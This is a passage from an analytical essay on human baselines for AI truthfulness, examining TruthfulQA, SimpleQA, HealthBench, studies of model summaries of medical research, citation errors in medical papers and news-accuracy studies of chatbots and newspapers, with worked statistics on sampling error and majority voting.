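Michael and colleagues tested models' confidence on a task whose difficulty is known. They gave a model a person's sex and current age, asked it to guess the person's age at death, and asked how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the true probability from American life tables. For the 1-year range, the models were 34.2% confident on average, but the true probability was 9.6%.

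They then calculated how much overconfidence rises as the best achievable score falls. If a model guesses well, a slope of 1 means that its confidence doesn't change with difficulty, and a slope of 0 means that its confidence falls as fast as its accuracy. The five models sold as reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had an average slope of 0.17. The six ordinary chat models averaged 0.73, and the oldest Claude model in the test reached 0.996, so it was about as confident when it had to guess within one year as within twenty. This fits an earlier finding in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) that the confidence of three chat models was less sensitive to difficulty than people's. Those models' confidence also changed with the role they were told to play, such as an expert or a layman, although their accuracy stayed the same.

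The hard–easy effect complicates any comparison of people's and models' confidence on popular myths. The psychology students got fewer than half of the 50 myths right, while Gemini got about nine in ten. On such a list, people would tend to look overconfident and Gemini underconfident even if both were equally good at judging their own knowledge. A fairer test would use questions about as hard for the people as for the model.

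## People with time and a search engine

A person who can look things up should avoid many of the errors that people make from memory. The best-known human score in research on AI truthfulness comes from such a person. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced a test of 817 questions and reported that a human participant gave true answers to 94% of those they tried. The best version of GPT-3 scored 58%.

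### Questions that invite popular errors

A language model can give a false answer because it has learned its training text badly. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 for 1241 × 123, it output 14,812 instead of 152,643. A model that has learned the text well can also give false answers by reproducing errors in the text. Lin and colleagues introduced the term *imitative falsehood* for these answers. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model predicted seven years of bad luck.

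A larger model predicts text better, so it should make fewer multiplication mistakes but repeat more superstitions. Early results fitted this prediction. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the smallest model gave true answers to 44% of the questions, and the largest, about 50 times its size, to only 27%. But the smallest model often avoided falsehood by saying nothing useful, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose with size, from 10% to 18%. Among models released soon afterwards, the largest did better than smaller ones, so the pattern is now mainly of historical interest.

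Lin and colleagues wrote all the questions themselves, in 38 categories including health, law and proverbs. They began with questions they thought some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model, and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380, which they did not test on the model.

Odd phrasing might also have caused the models' errors. To check, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to remove the misconception. For example, GPT-3's answers were that people can turn into pillars of salt but can't turn into trees. Larger models did better on the altered questions, so phrasing alone doesn't explain why they did worse on the originals.

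### The person behind the 94%

The human baseline comes from one outside researcher recruited by Lin and colleagues. The researcher had internet access and answered 250 randomly chosen questions, with a suggested time of two minutes each. Lin and colleagues marked the answers using the same procedure as for the models.

| Answers | Participant | GPT-3 with its best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 87% | 21% |
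| True but uninformative | 7% | 37% |
| False | 6% | 42% |

GPT-3 gave 58% true answers with the best prompt, which instructed it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. That reply counts as true, so most of its true answers told the user little or nothing. About two thirds of its informative answers were false, compared with about one in fifteen of the participant's. With the default prompt, GPT-3 gave true answers to only 20% of the questions.

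The participant could search the web and GPT-3 could not, which is a large advantage on this test. For example, Lin and colleagues' source for their answer about cracking one's knuckles is Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions, which anyone can find within two minutes. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a search engine and a text browser, makes for a fairer comparison. It did best among the newer models that Lin and colleagues added, but it was still far behind the participant.

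The 94% doesn't show how well an average person would answer from memory. The psychology students who answered from memory accepted more than half of the popular myths about their own subject. TruthfulQA covers some of the same ground, including how much of the brain people use, so an ordinary adult without web access might score far below 94%. Lin and colleagues chose questions that some people would answer falsely but didn't measure how many would, so their data can't be used to work out how far below.

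For a few questions, the true answer depends on who is speaking. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether it was a human and marked its answer, "Yes, I am," as false, but the human participant could truthfully have said the same.

### What 250 answers can show

Six percent of 250 is 15 false answers. The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

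With $\hat p = 0.06$, $n = 250$ and $z = 1.96$, the interval runs from about 4% to 10%. This is the plausible range for how often this one participant would say something false on similar questions under the same conditions.

The interval doesn't cover differences between people. Suppose that *m* people each answer *k* questions, that their underlying false-statement rates have a standard deviation of σ, and that their average rate is *p*. The standard error of their average score is then roughly

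$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{p(1-p)}{mk}}$$

Asking more questions shrinks only the second term. If σ were 5 percentage points, one person answering 250 questions would give a standard error of 5.2 points, and the same person answering all 817 would still give 5.1. Ten people answering 25 questions each, also 250 answers in total, would give 2.2. The 5 points are an assumption that can't be checked with a single participant, because estimating σ requires scores from more than one person.

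None of this undermines the conclusion that Lin and colleagues drew in 2021. GPT-3 was 36 points behind, and it is hard to believe that the gap arose because they recruited a researcher who was unusually good at using a search engine. But the 94% baseline becomes a problem when people use it to decide whether a much better model has overtaken humans.

### Disputed answers

A second outside researcher, the validator, checked the answer key by trying to pick the true answer from a pair of reference answers, one true and one false, for each of 100 questions. The validator disagreed with the key on 7% of them. With so few questions, the underlying rate could be from about 3% to 14%.

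Lin and colleagues suspect that about half of these cases were slips, since the validator spent less than two minutes on each question. They also think that five of the participant's 15 answers they marked false, or about 2% of all the participant's answers, reflect a real disagreement with the key. They roughly estimate that people who had read the instructions would dispute their marking on 2% to 6% of the questions. They reworded 43 questions after these checks, so the participant probably answered earlier versions of some questions.

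A careful speaker who never said anything false might therefore score only 94% to 98%. Within that range, a higher score may mean only that a speaker agrees with the answer key more often. If a model scored 96% on all 817 questions, sampling error could easily explain its two-point lead over the participant, even if the key were perfect. A score of 99% would be slightly suspicious, because a model could hardly reach it without matching the key on most of the disputed questions.

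*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) examined cases in which Meta's Llama 3.1 disagreed with the key, and found problems with some of the key's answers. According to the key, there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial for children's development, but some studies dispute this. The key also lists recreational cannabis as illegal in every Asian country, which was wrong while Thailand had decriminalised the drug, and the question doesn't specify recreational use. When asked who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar", Llama replied that people often attribute the line to Freud without solid evidence. That answer is at least as good as the key's, which is that the speaker is unknown, but Llama lost the point.

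### Choosing questions that models get wrong

Removing questions because one of two speakers answers them correctly makes that speaker look less truthful by comparison. Suppose a person and a model each answer 300 of 1,000 questions falsely, a rate of 30%, and their errors are unrelated. If a tester drops 500 questions that the model gets right, the model's false-statement rate rises to 300 out of 500, or 60%, while the person's stays at about 30%.

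In TruthfulQA, models' errors are related to people's errors, because models learn imitative falsehoods from text that people wrote. The filter would therefore tend to keep questions that many people also get wrong from memory. But a participant with a search engine can avoid these errors, so combining the filter with web access favours the person more than either would alone.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of the filter's effect. Lin and colleagues rated each answer's truth from 0 to 1 and give GPT-3's average for the whole test and for the 380 unfiltered questions. Those two averages are enough to calculate the average for the 437 filtered questions.

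| GPT-3 prompt | All questions | Unfiltered | Filtered (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Best | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

With the default prompt, which Lin and colleagues used for filtering, GPT-3 did only half as well on the filtered questions as on the unfiltered ones. With the best prompt, the filter made almost no difference, so it explains very little of the gap between 58% and 94%. The unfiltered questions are not a neutral sample either, because Lin and colleagues wrote them after spending a lot of time learning what GPT-3 gets wrong. No one can calculate how much that matters.

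Test-makers still select questions that are hard for models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test of models' recall that keeps only such questions, although Wikipedia contains all the answers. A person with a search engine would have a considerable advantage on such a test.

### The human check in SimpleQA

SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which OpenAI compared its two small models, also has a human score in the nineties. AI trainers, people OpenAI employed to write and check such data, wrote its 4,326 questions and linked each one to a page that supported the answer (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). The trainer who wrote a question then looked at four answers from OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. A second trainer answered it independently, and Wei and colleagues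 dropped it if the two trainers disagreed.

The selection favoured people in two ways, because a question was kept only if two people had found the same answer and at least one model answer was wrong.

Wei and colleagues then had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions. ChatGPT marked the answers and scored the trainer at 94.4%. The researchers manually reviewed the 56 answers that ChatGPT had marked wrong.

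| What had gone wrong | Answers |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT had marked a correct answer as wrong | 15 |
| The trainer had answered incompletely | 7 |
| The trainer had contradicted the source they cited | 6 |
| The question or its reference answer was faulty | 28 |

The trainer was clearly at fault for only 13 of the 1,000 answers. Wei and colleagues found 28 faulty questions, from which they estimate that about 3% of the test is faulty. One of these questions was about John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which an exhibition had shown in two different years.

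This score is close to TruthfulQA's 94% only by coincidence. On TruthfulQA, a person could get full marks for truth by declining to answer, while the trainer had to find the right answer. Wei and colleagues also present the exercise as a check on their data rather than as a human baseline. It shows that a person with sources can nearly always find an answer that two others have already found. GPT-4o, which answered from memory, got 38% right and 61% wrong, but comparing it with the trainer mostly measures the value of looking things up.

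A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the test to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. The original was repetitive, with 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. After removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics, they had 1,218 questions, and they discarded 145 (12%) because the questions were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. The earlier estimate of 3% could still be right, because Haas and colleagues had preferred questions that three leading models all missed, and good models are especially likely to miss faulty questions. Selecting for difficulty therefore tends to raise the share of faulty questions in a test.

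Haas and colleagues' corrections also changed the scores, which they report as F1, the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions a model gets right, and the share of its attempted answers that are right. Removing faulty questions and accepting reasonable ranges for numbers raised the F1 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 58.4. They then dropped the 73 easiest questions to leave room for progress, which lowered the F1 to 55.6. They give no human score for the corrected test, and the third trainer's 94.4% does not apply to it.

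### Reading the scores of newer models

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on the corrected SimpleQA in September 2025. Without tools, it got 55% right and 44% wrong. Claude Opus 4 usually abstained, so it got 19% right and 16% wrong. Newer models have since replaced both.

In 2025, models with tools such as web search were already nearly perfect on the corrected test. These models have probably caught up with people who can search when the questions are short and have answers on the web, though the human score comes from a different selection of questions.

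There is no comparable score for people without a search engine. Hardly anyone would know the answer to a SimpleQA question such as whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. If the tester allowed it, most people would presumably say they didn't know. They would get almost nothing right but also say very little that was false, so they could easily be more truthful than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

SimpleQA's answers are public, so they may be in models' training data. The 2025 scores suggest that this had not helped much by then, since a model that had memorised the answers would have scored far above 55%.

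TruthfulQA is much harder to interpret. Haas and colleagues count it among the tests that modern models have saturated, meaning that scores are too high to tell good models apart. Bang and colleagues attribute this to the presence of the questions in training data. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the answers and would get a share *a* of the others right, its score is

$$c + (1-c)\,a$$

A model that had memorised 70% of the answers and got 80% of the rest right would score 94%, the same as the participant. Memorising the answers isn't pure cheating, because a model that has learned the truth about broken mirrors will tell it to its users. But the score would then be a poor guide to how the model handles misconceptions outside the test.

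The format creates another problem. The participant wrote answers in their own words, whereas most later papers use a multiple-choice version called MC1. In MC1, the model doesn't write anything. The evaluator calculates how probable the model finds each listed answer by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities of its words (strictly, of word fragments called tokens):

$$\log P(\text{answer}) = \sum_i \log P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{question and earlier words})$$

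MC1 counts the answer with the highest total log-probability as the model's choice. Each extra word lowers the total, so long answers tend to lose, and an answer in the model's usual tone has an advantage whether or not it is true. Bang and colleagues found more than 200 questions, about a quarter of the test, on which Llama 3.1 may have been factually right but was scored as wrong. MC1 scores should therefore not be compared with the human score of 94% at all.

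Test-takers could also exploit the multiple-choice version by looking for the odd one out among the answers. In 2025, Lin and colleagues replaced it with a version that offers one true and one false answer per question. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) report in *Judging by the Cover* that current models come close to the human baseline on this version. But they also trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as length and number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it picked out true answers with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

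Negation was by far the most useful clue. It is partly a legitimate one, since the truth about a superstition is usually that nothing happens. But it also means that someone who tends to choose answers containing "not" gains points, much as someone who tends to answer "false" does on a list of myths. Namjoo and colleagues also cite a language model that reached 83% without the questions. Some of that may be real knowledge, because one can tell that vampires don't exist without knowing the question.

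Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs with the strongest clues to the right answer, leaving 476 of 790. The classifier's accuracy on the remaining pairs is 52%. Fourteen models, most of them small, ranked in a similar order on the reduced and full sets (a rank correlation of 0.915), so the clues don't seem to have made the old rankings worthless.

Published TruthfulQA scores are also inconsistent. Namjoo and colleagues describe current models as close to the human baseline, but report that the best score on one public leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9%, by a small model called Granite 3.3 8B. Presumably the developers of the strongest models no longer submit results there, and scores from different formats may be mixed together.

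A new human baseline with many participants and the same format for people and models would help. It would be harder to collect than in 2021, because a participant with a search engine can now find TruthfulQA and its answers.

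## Experts and published professional work

People now ask chatbots to explain test results, summarise studies and report the news, which used to be work for professionals. Professionals are therefore a sensible baseline for these tasks. But an "expert baseline" may be based on specialists answering in their own field, specialists answering outside it, or finished texts that others have edited and checked. The same person can have a different error rate in each case.

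Specialists know much less outside their own field. Skilled people from other fields answered only about half as many GPQA science questions correctly as the experts did, even with web access. This gap leads to more false statements when specialists don't notice that they have left their field. A cardiologist who refers a patient with a rash to a dermatologist makes no false statement, but she may well make one if a test forces her to choose an answer or if she trusts her general training too much.

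Published work differs from both because the author decides what to write about. Suppose a specialist is right 95% of the time on 80 questions in her subject and 70% of the time on 20 harder ones. If she has to answer all 100, she gives 10 false answers. If she writes an article, she can leave out the 20 harder points, so she makes 4 false statements in 80, or 5%. An editor who corrects half of those lowers the rate to 2.5%, though her knowledge hasn't changed. A chatbot's user chooses the questions and reads the first draft, so anyone who compares its answers with published work is crediting people for editing and for what they left out.

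### Doctors answering health questions

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) tests models on 5,000 health conversations. For each one, physicians wrote criteria that award points for useful content, such as advice to seek urgent care, and deduct points for wrong or harmful content. A language model checks each reply against the criteria. For the human baseline, some physicians wrote replies without AI, while others could start from replies by OpenAI's 2024 or April 2025 models.

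Physicians who worked without AI scored lower than the models. Those who started from the models' 2024 replies improved on them, but those who started from newer replies, produced within a year of those, made no improvement that this test could detect.

The doctors' lower scores don't show that they said more false things, because the criteria reward a reply for what it includes, which favours long and thorough replies. A doctor who writes only "Go to hospital now" may have given the most important advice and said nothing false, but she misses any points for explaining the likely cause. Physicians wrote the criteria, so it is hard to argue that the test ignores medical judgement, but the criteria describe an ideal reply that is more complete than most doctors would write to a real patient.

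The result for the newer drafts is also ambiguous. Those drafts may have contained few errors to correct, or the doctors may have overlooked the errors, as other professional readers have done with fluent AI text.

### Summaries of medical research

Summaries allow a stricter check, because anyone can compare a summary's conclusions with the original. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared three models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles in NEJM Journal Watch, where specialists write for other doctors.

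A text's conclusions counted as *generalised* if they referred to whole categories instead of the people studied, used the present tense, or recommended an action. By this measure, the models' summaries differed significantly from the original articles, but the specialists' summaries did not. The odds of a summary containing a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the specialists (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

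Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If *p* is the share of summaries with generalised conclusions, the result means

$$\frac{p_{\text{models}}}{1-p_{\text{models}}} = 4.85 \times \frac{p_{\text{specialists}}}{1-p_{\text{specialists}}}$$

If 30% of the specialists' summaries contained a generalised conclusion, the formula gives 68% for the models, a little over twice as many. The paper's abstract is therefore inaccurate in saying that the models generalised nearly five times as often.

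The models also varied much more than the average suggests. Converted to odds ratios, Peters and Chin-Yee's regression results are about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo (accessed through OpenAI's API), 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. They did not compare Claude with the specialists.

A larger experiment did include Claude among ten models that summarised abstracts, the short summaries researchers write of their own papers. Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries had one under each set of instructions.

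| Model | Plain request | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

A user who asked for accuracy therefore got broader claims from every model here except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee report that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, but this is partly due to sample size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised in 40% of its summaries, twice the rate of the originals, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.064).

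Whether this makes the models less truthful depends on the claim. One trial found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not" significantly increase them. ChatGPT's version is broader but may well be true. Llama's description of the diabetes drug dulaglutide as effective and safe for young people is more worrying, because the trial compared two doses with a placebo over 26 weeks. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were warranted, so they measured faithfulness to a source rather than truth.

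House style may account for part of the gap. Leading medical journals often prefer the past tense for results, and specialists who write for these journals' readers may use it without considering how broadly a finding applies. Developers could close this part of the gap by telling a model to write in the past tense, as Peters and Chin-Yee recommend.

They also acknowledge that Journal Watch authors are an unusually careful comparison group. University press offices have more reason to exaggerate, because they want attention and funding. The same model summaries might have looked restrained compared with press releases.

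### How often papers misquote their sources

Texts published in medical journals can misrepresent their sources. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies in which researchers looked up the sources that medical texts cited. The studies covered about 32,000 "quotations", which here means any claims with a reference attached, whether or not they repeat the source's words.

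| Type of error | Share of quotations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 16.9% | 14.1–20.0% |
| Major error | 8.0% | 6.4–10.0% |
| Minor error | 7.8% | 5.7–10.5% |

In a typical major error, an author made a firm claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources with no mention of the condition. One minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many studies also count it as an error to cite a review article for a finding that the review took from another paper.

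These percentages don't measure how often statements are false, because a claim can be true even if the cited paper doesn't support it. The same applies to the unsupported citations that the Halluhard test counts as hallucinations. The claim in the abscess example is plainly false, though the error is small.

The same two researchers had reached a much higher figure ten years earlier. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error and 11.9% a major one. The difference comes from the denominator, not from authors becoming more careful. Many studies report how many references they checked, not how many quotations, and authors quote each reference 1.56 times on average. If researchers find 25 errors among 100 references, the error rate looks like 25%, but those references account for 156 quotations, so the rate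 per quotation is 16%.

In the newer analysis, Baethge and Jergas estimated the missing numbers of quotations for 22 studies. When they applied the same method to their old set of studies, the error rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%, almost exactly the new figure. They found no trend in the error rate over nearly four decades. Their correction may go too far, since the error rate was 12.7% in the studies where they estimated the number of quotations and 21.5% in the others.

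Error rates were somewhat lower in journals with a higher *impact factor*, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* points out that physicians and the public are less likely to notice errors than people who study the specific topic. A doctor reading outside her specialty may therefore unknowingly repeat a published error.

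### News answers and newspaper stories

The best-known study on news comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants, which could all search the web, answered 30 questions in May and June 2025. The questions were based on what audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?"

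The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. 31% had a significant problem with sourcing, 20% with accuracy and 14% with missing context, and some had several problems. The 20% is the closest to a false-statement rate. It includes altered or invented quotations and counts only inaccuracies that could materially mislead a reader. Headlines about the 45% figure can easily give the mistaken impression that all of those answers were false.

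Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing problem, with significant faults in 72% of its answers, compared with 18% for the other three assistants. All four had nearly equal rates of accuracy faults, from 18% to 22%.

Baethge and Jergas's rate for medical papers (8.0% of quotations with a major error) looks far better than 31%, but it refers to single quotations, while the EBU counted whole answers. If each citation has a chance *e* of being seriously wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that a text with *n* citations contains at least one such error is

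$$1-(1-e)^n$$

If *e* is 8% and there are four citations, this gives 28%. So the sourcing figure alone is not enough to conclude that AI assistants misuse individual sources more often than medical authors do. The EBU also counted answers that gave no source, which have no equivalent among the quotations in medical papers.

#### Errors in newspapers

The EBU study had no human comparison group, but research on newspaper errors goes back to the 1930s. Scott Maier published the largest American study in 2005. He sent 4,800 articles from 14 newspapers to the people and institutions they cited and asked them to assess the articles' accuracy, according to Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006). The final count included 3,287 stories, with an average of 1.36 errors each, according to a table that the journalism researcher Jonathan Stray reproduces from Maier's paper.

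Sources reported a factual error in nearly half of the stories, according to Porlezza and Russ-Mohl, and the share rises to 61% if subjective errors are added. Subjective errors include misleading quotes, omitted information and hype, according to the *American Journalism Review*. People who cite the study often say that 61% of stories contained factual errors, as the Zurich newspaper did. When Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl repeated the study in Europe, sources reported factual errors in 60% of Swiss stories and 52% of Italian ones, compared with 48% in the United States.

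In the EBU data, journalists found minor or significant inaccuracies in 48% of the AI answers, leaving aside the separate question about quotations. The similarity to the figure for American newspapers is a coincidence, so it is not evidence that AI assistants are as accurate as those newspapers.

Length alone could change the comparison. The formula for citations also works for factual statements. If a newspaper story makes 40 statements that its sources can check, an error in 48% of stories corresponds to an error in about 1.6% of statements. If an AI answer makes 10 such statements, an error in 48% of answers corresponds to an error in about 6.3% of statements. Neither study counted statements, so the 40 and the 10 are guesses, but they show that the error rate per statement could differ fourfold even when the same percentage of stories and answers contain errors.

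The judges also differed in what they knew. Someone quoted in a newspaper story knows what they said and how to spell their name, so they catch errors that no outside fact-checker would find. They may also dislike how the story portrays them and call a fair summary wrong. Poynter (2012) reports that misquotations and inaccurate headlines were the most common factual errors in both the American and the Swiss study. The EBU's journalists lacked this inside knowledge, so they might well have marked an assistant's answer as correct when it accurately repeated a newspaper's mistake.

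Reporters have to find out things that nobody has published yet, often in a few hours, while an assistant can mostly rely on what reporters have already written. Newspaper stories would therefore be likely to contain more errors even if the reporters and the assistant were equally careful. On the other hand, the EBU's prompts also asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have added to the sourcing problems.

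The newspaper figure is also uncertain because about 30% of Maier's sources did not respond. The American rate would fall from 48% to 33% if none of their stories contained a factual error, and rise to 64% if all of them did.

A direct comparison would not be hard to design. Journalists could answer the same 30 questions under a time limit, and raters could judge their answers alongside the assistants' without knowing who or what had written each one. The EBU hid the assistants' names from its raters but gave them no human answers to judge. The raters also worked for broadcasters whose material the assistants used and sometimes misrepresented, which gave them a reason to be strict.

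The EBU acknowledges that all media organisations make such errors but says they have robust processes for correcting them. American evidence gives little support to that defence. Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* reports that none of the newspapers in Maier's study corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed articles. When 130 of the sources asked for a correction, the papers published four. These data are more than twenty years old and come from newspapers, not public broadcasters, so the EBU's members may do better, but it would take measurement to show that they correct most of their mistakes.

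#### Later tests of news answers

The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024. In its own ratings, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37% within six months, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the original 45%, although companies had replaced the models tested.

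Other groups have tested newer chatbots, with widely varying results. In May 2026 the start-up Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of answers to questions about elections, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. In October, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbot products. It found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers, and a clear error or a misleading claim in 10.9%, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

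A sevenfold difference within half a year is unlikely to come from better models alone. Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, and the two groups asked different questions of different products. Even within the October test, the product mattered more than the question. Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had partly used its programming interface. The researchers replied that they had compared the interface with the ordinary website and found similar results.

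A study that asks each chatbot a question only once can miss inconsistency in its answers. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were usually right and that the chatbots resisted well-known misinformation. But some gave different answers on different days. One question was when England had last won a major football trophy. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but several chatbots said 2025 on some days and 2022 on others.

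None of these later tests measured people. The closest to a human baseline is a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, of how chatbots and search engines handle falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. A person who looked up the same topics would have had to sort through those search results, and her answers might have been better or worse than the chatbots' depending on how well she judged the pages.

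### Overconfidence and disagreement among experts

Experts may seem a poor standard if they overstate their conclusions or contradict one another. Peters and Chin-Yee cite studies which found that scientists often generalise beyond their evidence. Conventions also vary between fields. In Peters and Chin-Yee's own sample, 20 of 100 abstracts from medical journals had a generalised conclusion, compared with 88 of 100 from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. A model that generalised in half of its summaries would therefore do so more often than the medical abstracts but less often than the general science ones.

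Experts' overconfidence is less of a problem when they serve as the comparison group than when they serve as judges. A baseline of doctors should include their overconfident mistakes, because patients are exposed to those mistakes too. But if the same doctors write the answer key, their mistakes are counted as correct answers.

Disagreement between judges can at least be measured. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two raters agree (*p*ₒ) with how often they would agree by chance (*p*ₑ):

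$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Seven of the studies that Baethge and Jergas pooled reported kappa, with an average of 0.73. If two raters each marked 17% of quotations as wrong, they would agree on 72% of quotations by chance, and a kappa of 0.73 would mean that they agreed on about 92%.

Most of the agreement between the two raters is on quotations that both consider correct. When one marks a quotation as wrong, the other agrees only about 78% of the time. The error rate is 13% if researchers count only the quotations that both raters reject, and 21% if they count every quotation that either rejects. A model whose error rate falls between those two figures is not clearly better or worse than the human authors.

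Agreement between experts also doesn't prove accuracy, because experts with the same training may share the same mistake. Agreement is more informative when raters can check a source than when they have to use their judgement. People who look up the same citation will usually see the same thing, but journalists may well disagree about an answer to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", one of the EBU's questions. Excluding sourcing problems, the EBU's raters found significant problems in 40% of the answers to that question, compared with 9% of the answers to a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

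The EBU gives no figure for agreement between its raters, so readers can't tell how much of that 40% reflects errors and how much reflects differences of opinion. Project teams reviewed every significant problem that the journalists reported, which would have removed some false alarms. But nobody did a similar review of the answers that the journalists had passed as accurate, so errors the journalists missed probably stayed in the data as correct answers.

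## How the choice of comparison group changes the verdict

Suppose three groups of people and a language model answer the same 100 factual questions. The numbers below are invented but consistent with the evidence so far. People who answer from memory repeat many popular errors, as in the myth studies, while people with a search engine make few, like the participant in TruthfulQA. Experts rely on their own knowledge and are more willing to say they don't know.

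| Speaker | Answered | False | Errors among answers given | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 95 | 35 | 36.8% | 60 |
| Aided people | 98 | 6 | 6.1% | 92 |
| Experts | 80 | 3 | 3.8% | 77 |
| Model | 96 | 10 | 10.4% | 86 |

The model does better than the unaided people and worse than the aided people on every measure. Its developer could say that it is more truthful than people, a critic could say that it is less truthful, and both would be describing the same test accurately.

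Whether the model does better than the experts depends on the measure, because it gives nine more correct answers but also seven more false ones. Someone preparing for a pub quiz would probably prefer the model, while someone asking about the dose of a medicine should prefer the experts, who say "I don't know" more often and are seldom wrong when they answer.

A real test would need more than 100 questions to establish the smaller gaps. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference between two false-statement rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 0.05 threshold, an evaluator needs roughly

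$$n = \frac{(1.96+1.28)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

questions for each speaker. For the model's 10% and the aided people's 6%, this is about 960. Putting the same questions to both usually lowers the number somewhat, because some questions are hard for everyone.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a similar calculation, based on an earlier study in which AI alone got 87.7% right, people alone 80.6%, and people working with AI 89.3%. The researchers needed 250 questions to detect the difference in accuracy between AI alone and people alone, but 1,500 to detect the smaller difference between AI alone and people working with AI. The earlier study also suggests that an employer deciding whether to replace fact-checkers with an AI system should compare the system with fact-checkers who use it, since they may do better than the system or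 fact-checkers alone.

The same project chose its questions partly because AI does much better than laypeople on many of them. This makes sense for studying how people and AI work together, but a lay baseline from these questions would make ordinary people look less truthful than they are on other questions. TruthfulQA and SimpleQA had the opposite bias, because their filters removed questions that models answered correctly.

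### The average person and the majority

A human baseline can be the average score of individuals or the score of their majority vote, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose that 23 people, about as many as rated each statement in the study of common sense, vote on true-or-false questions. Each is right 64% of the time, close to the 63% of answers that the unaided people above get right. If their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right about a question is

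$$\sum_{k=12}^{23}\binom{23}{k}\,0.64^k\,0.36^{\,23-k} \approx 0.92$$

A model that is right 90% of the time would score 26 percentage points higher than the average voter but two points lower than the majority.

The majority does so well because independent errors tend to be outvoted. But shared misconceptions cause errors that are not independent. Many people have heard the same falsehood, and repetition has made it seem truer to them, so they make the same mistake.

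To see how much this matters, suppose that three quarters of the questions are ordinary ones, on which each person is right 80% of the time. The rest concern popular misconceptions, on which each person is right only 16% of the time. The average is still 64%:

$$0.75 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.16 = 0.64$$

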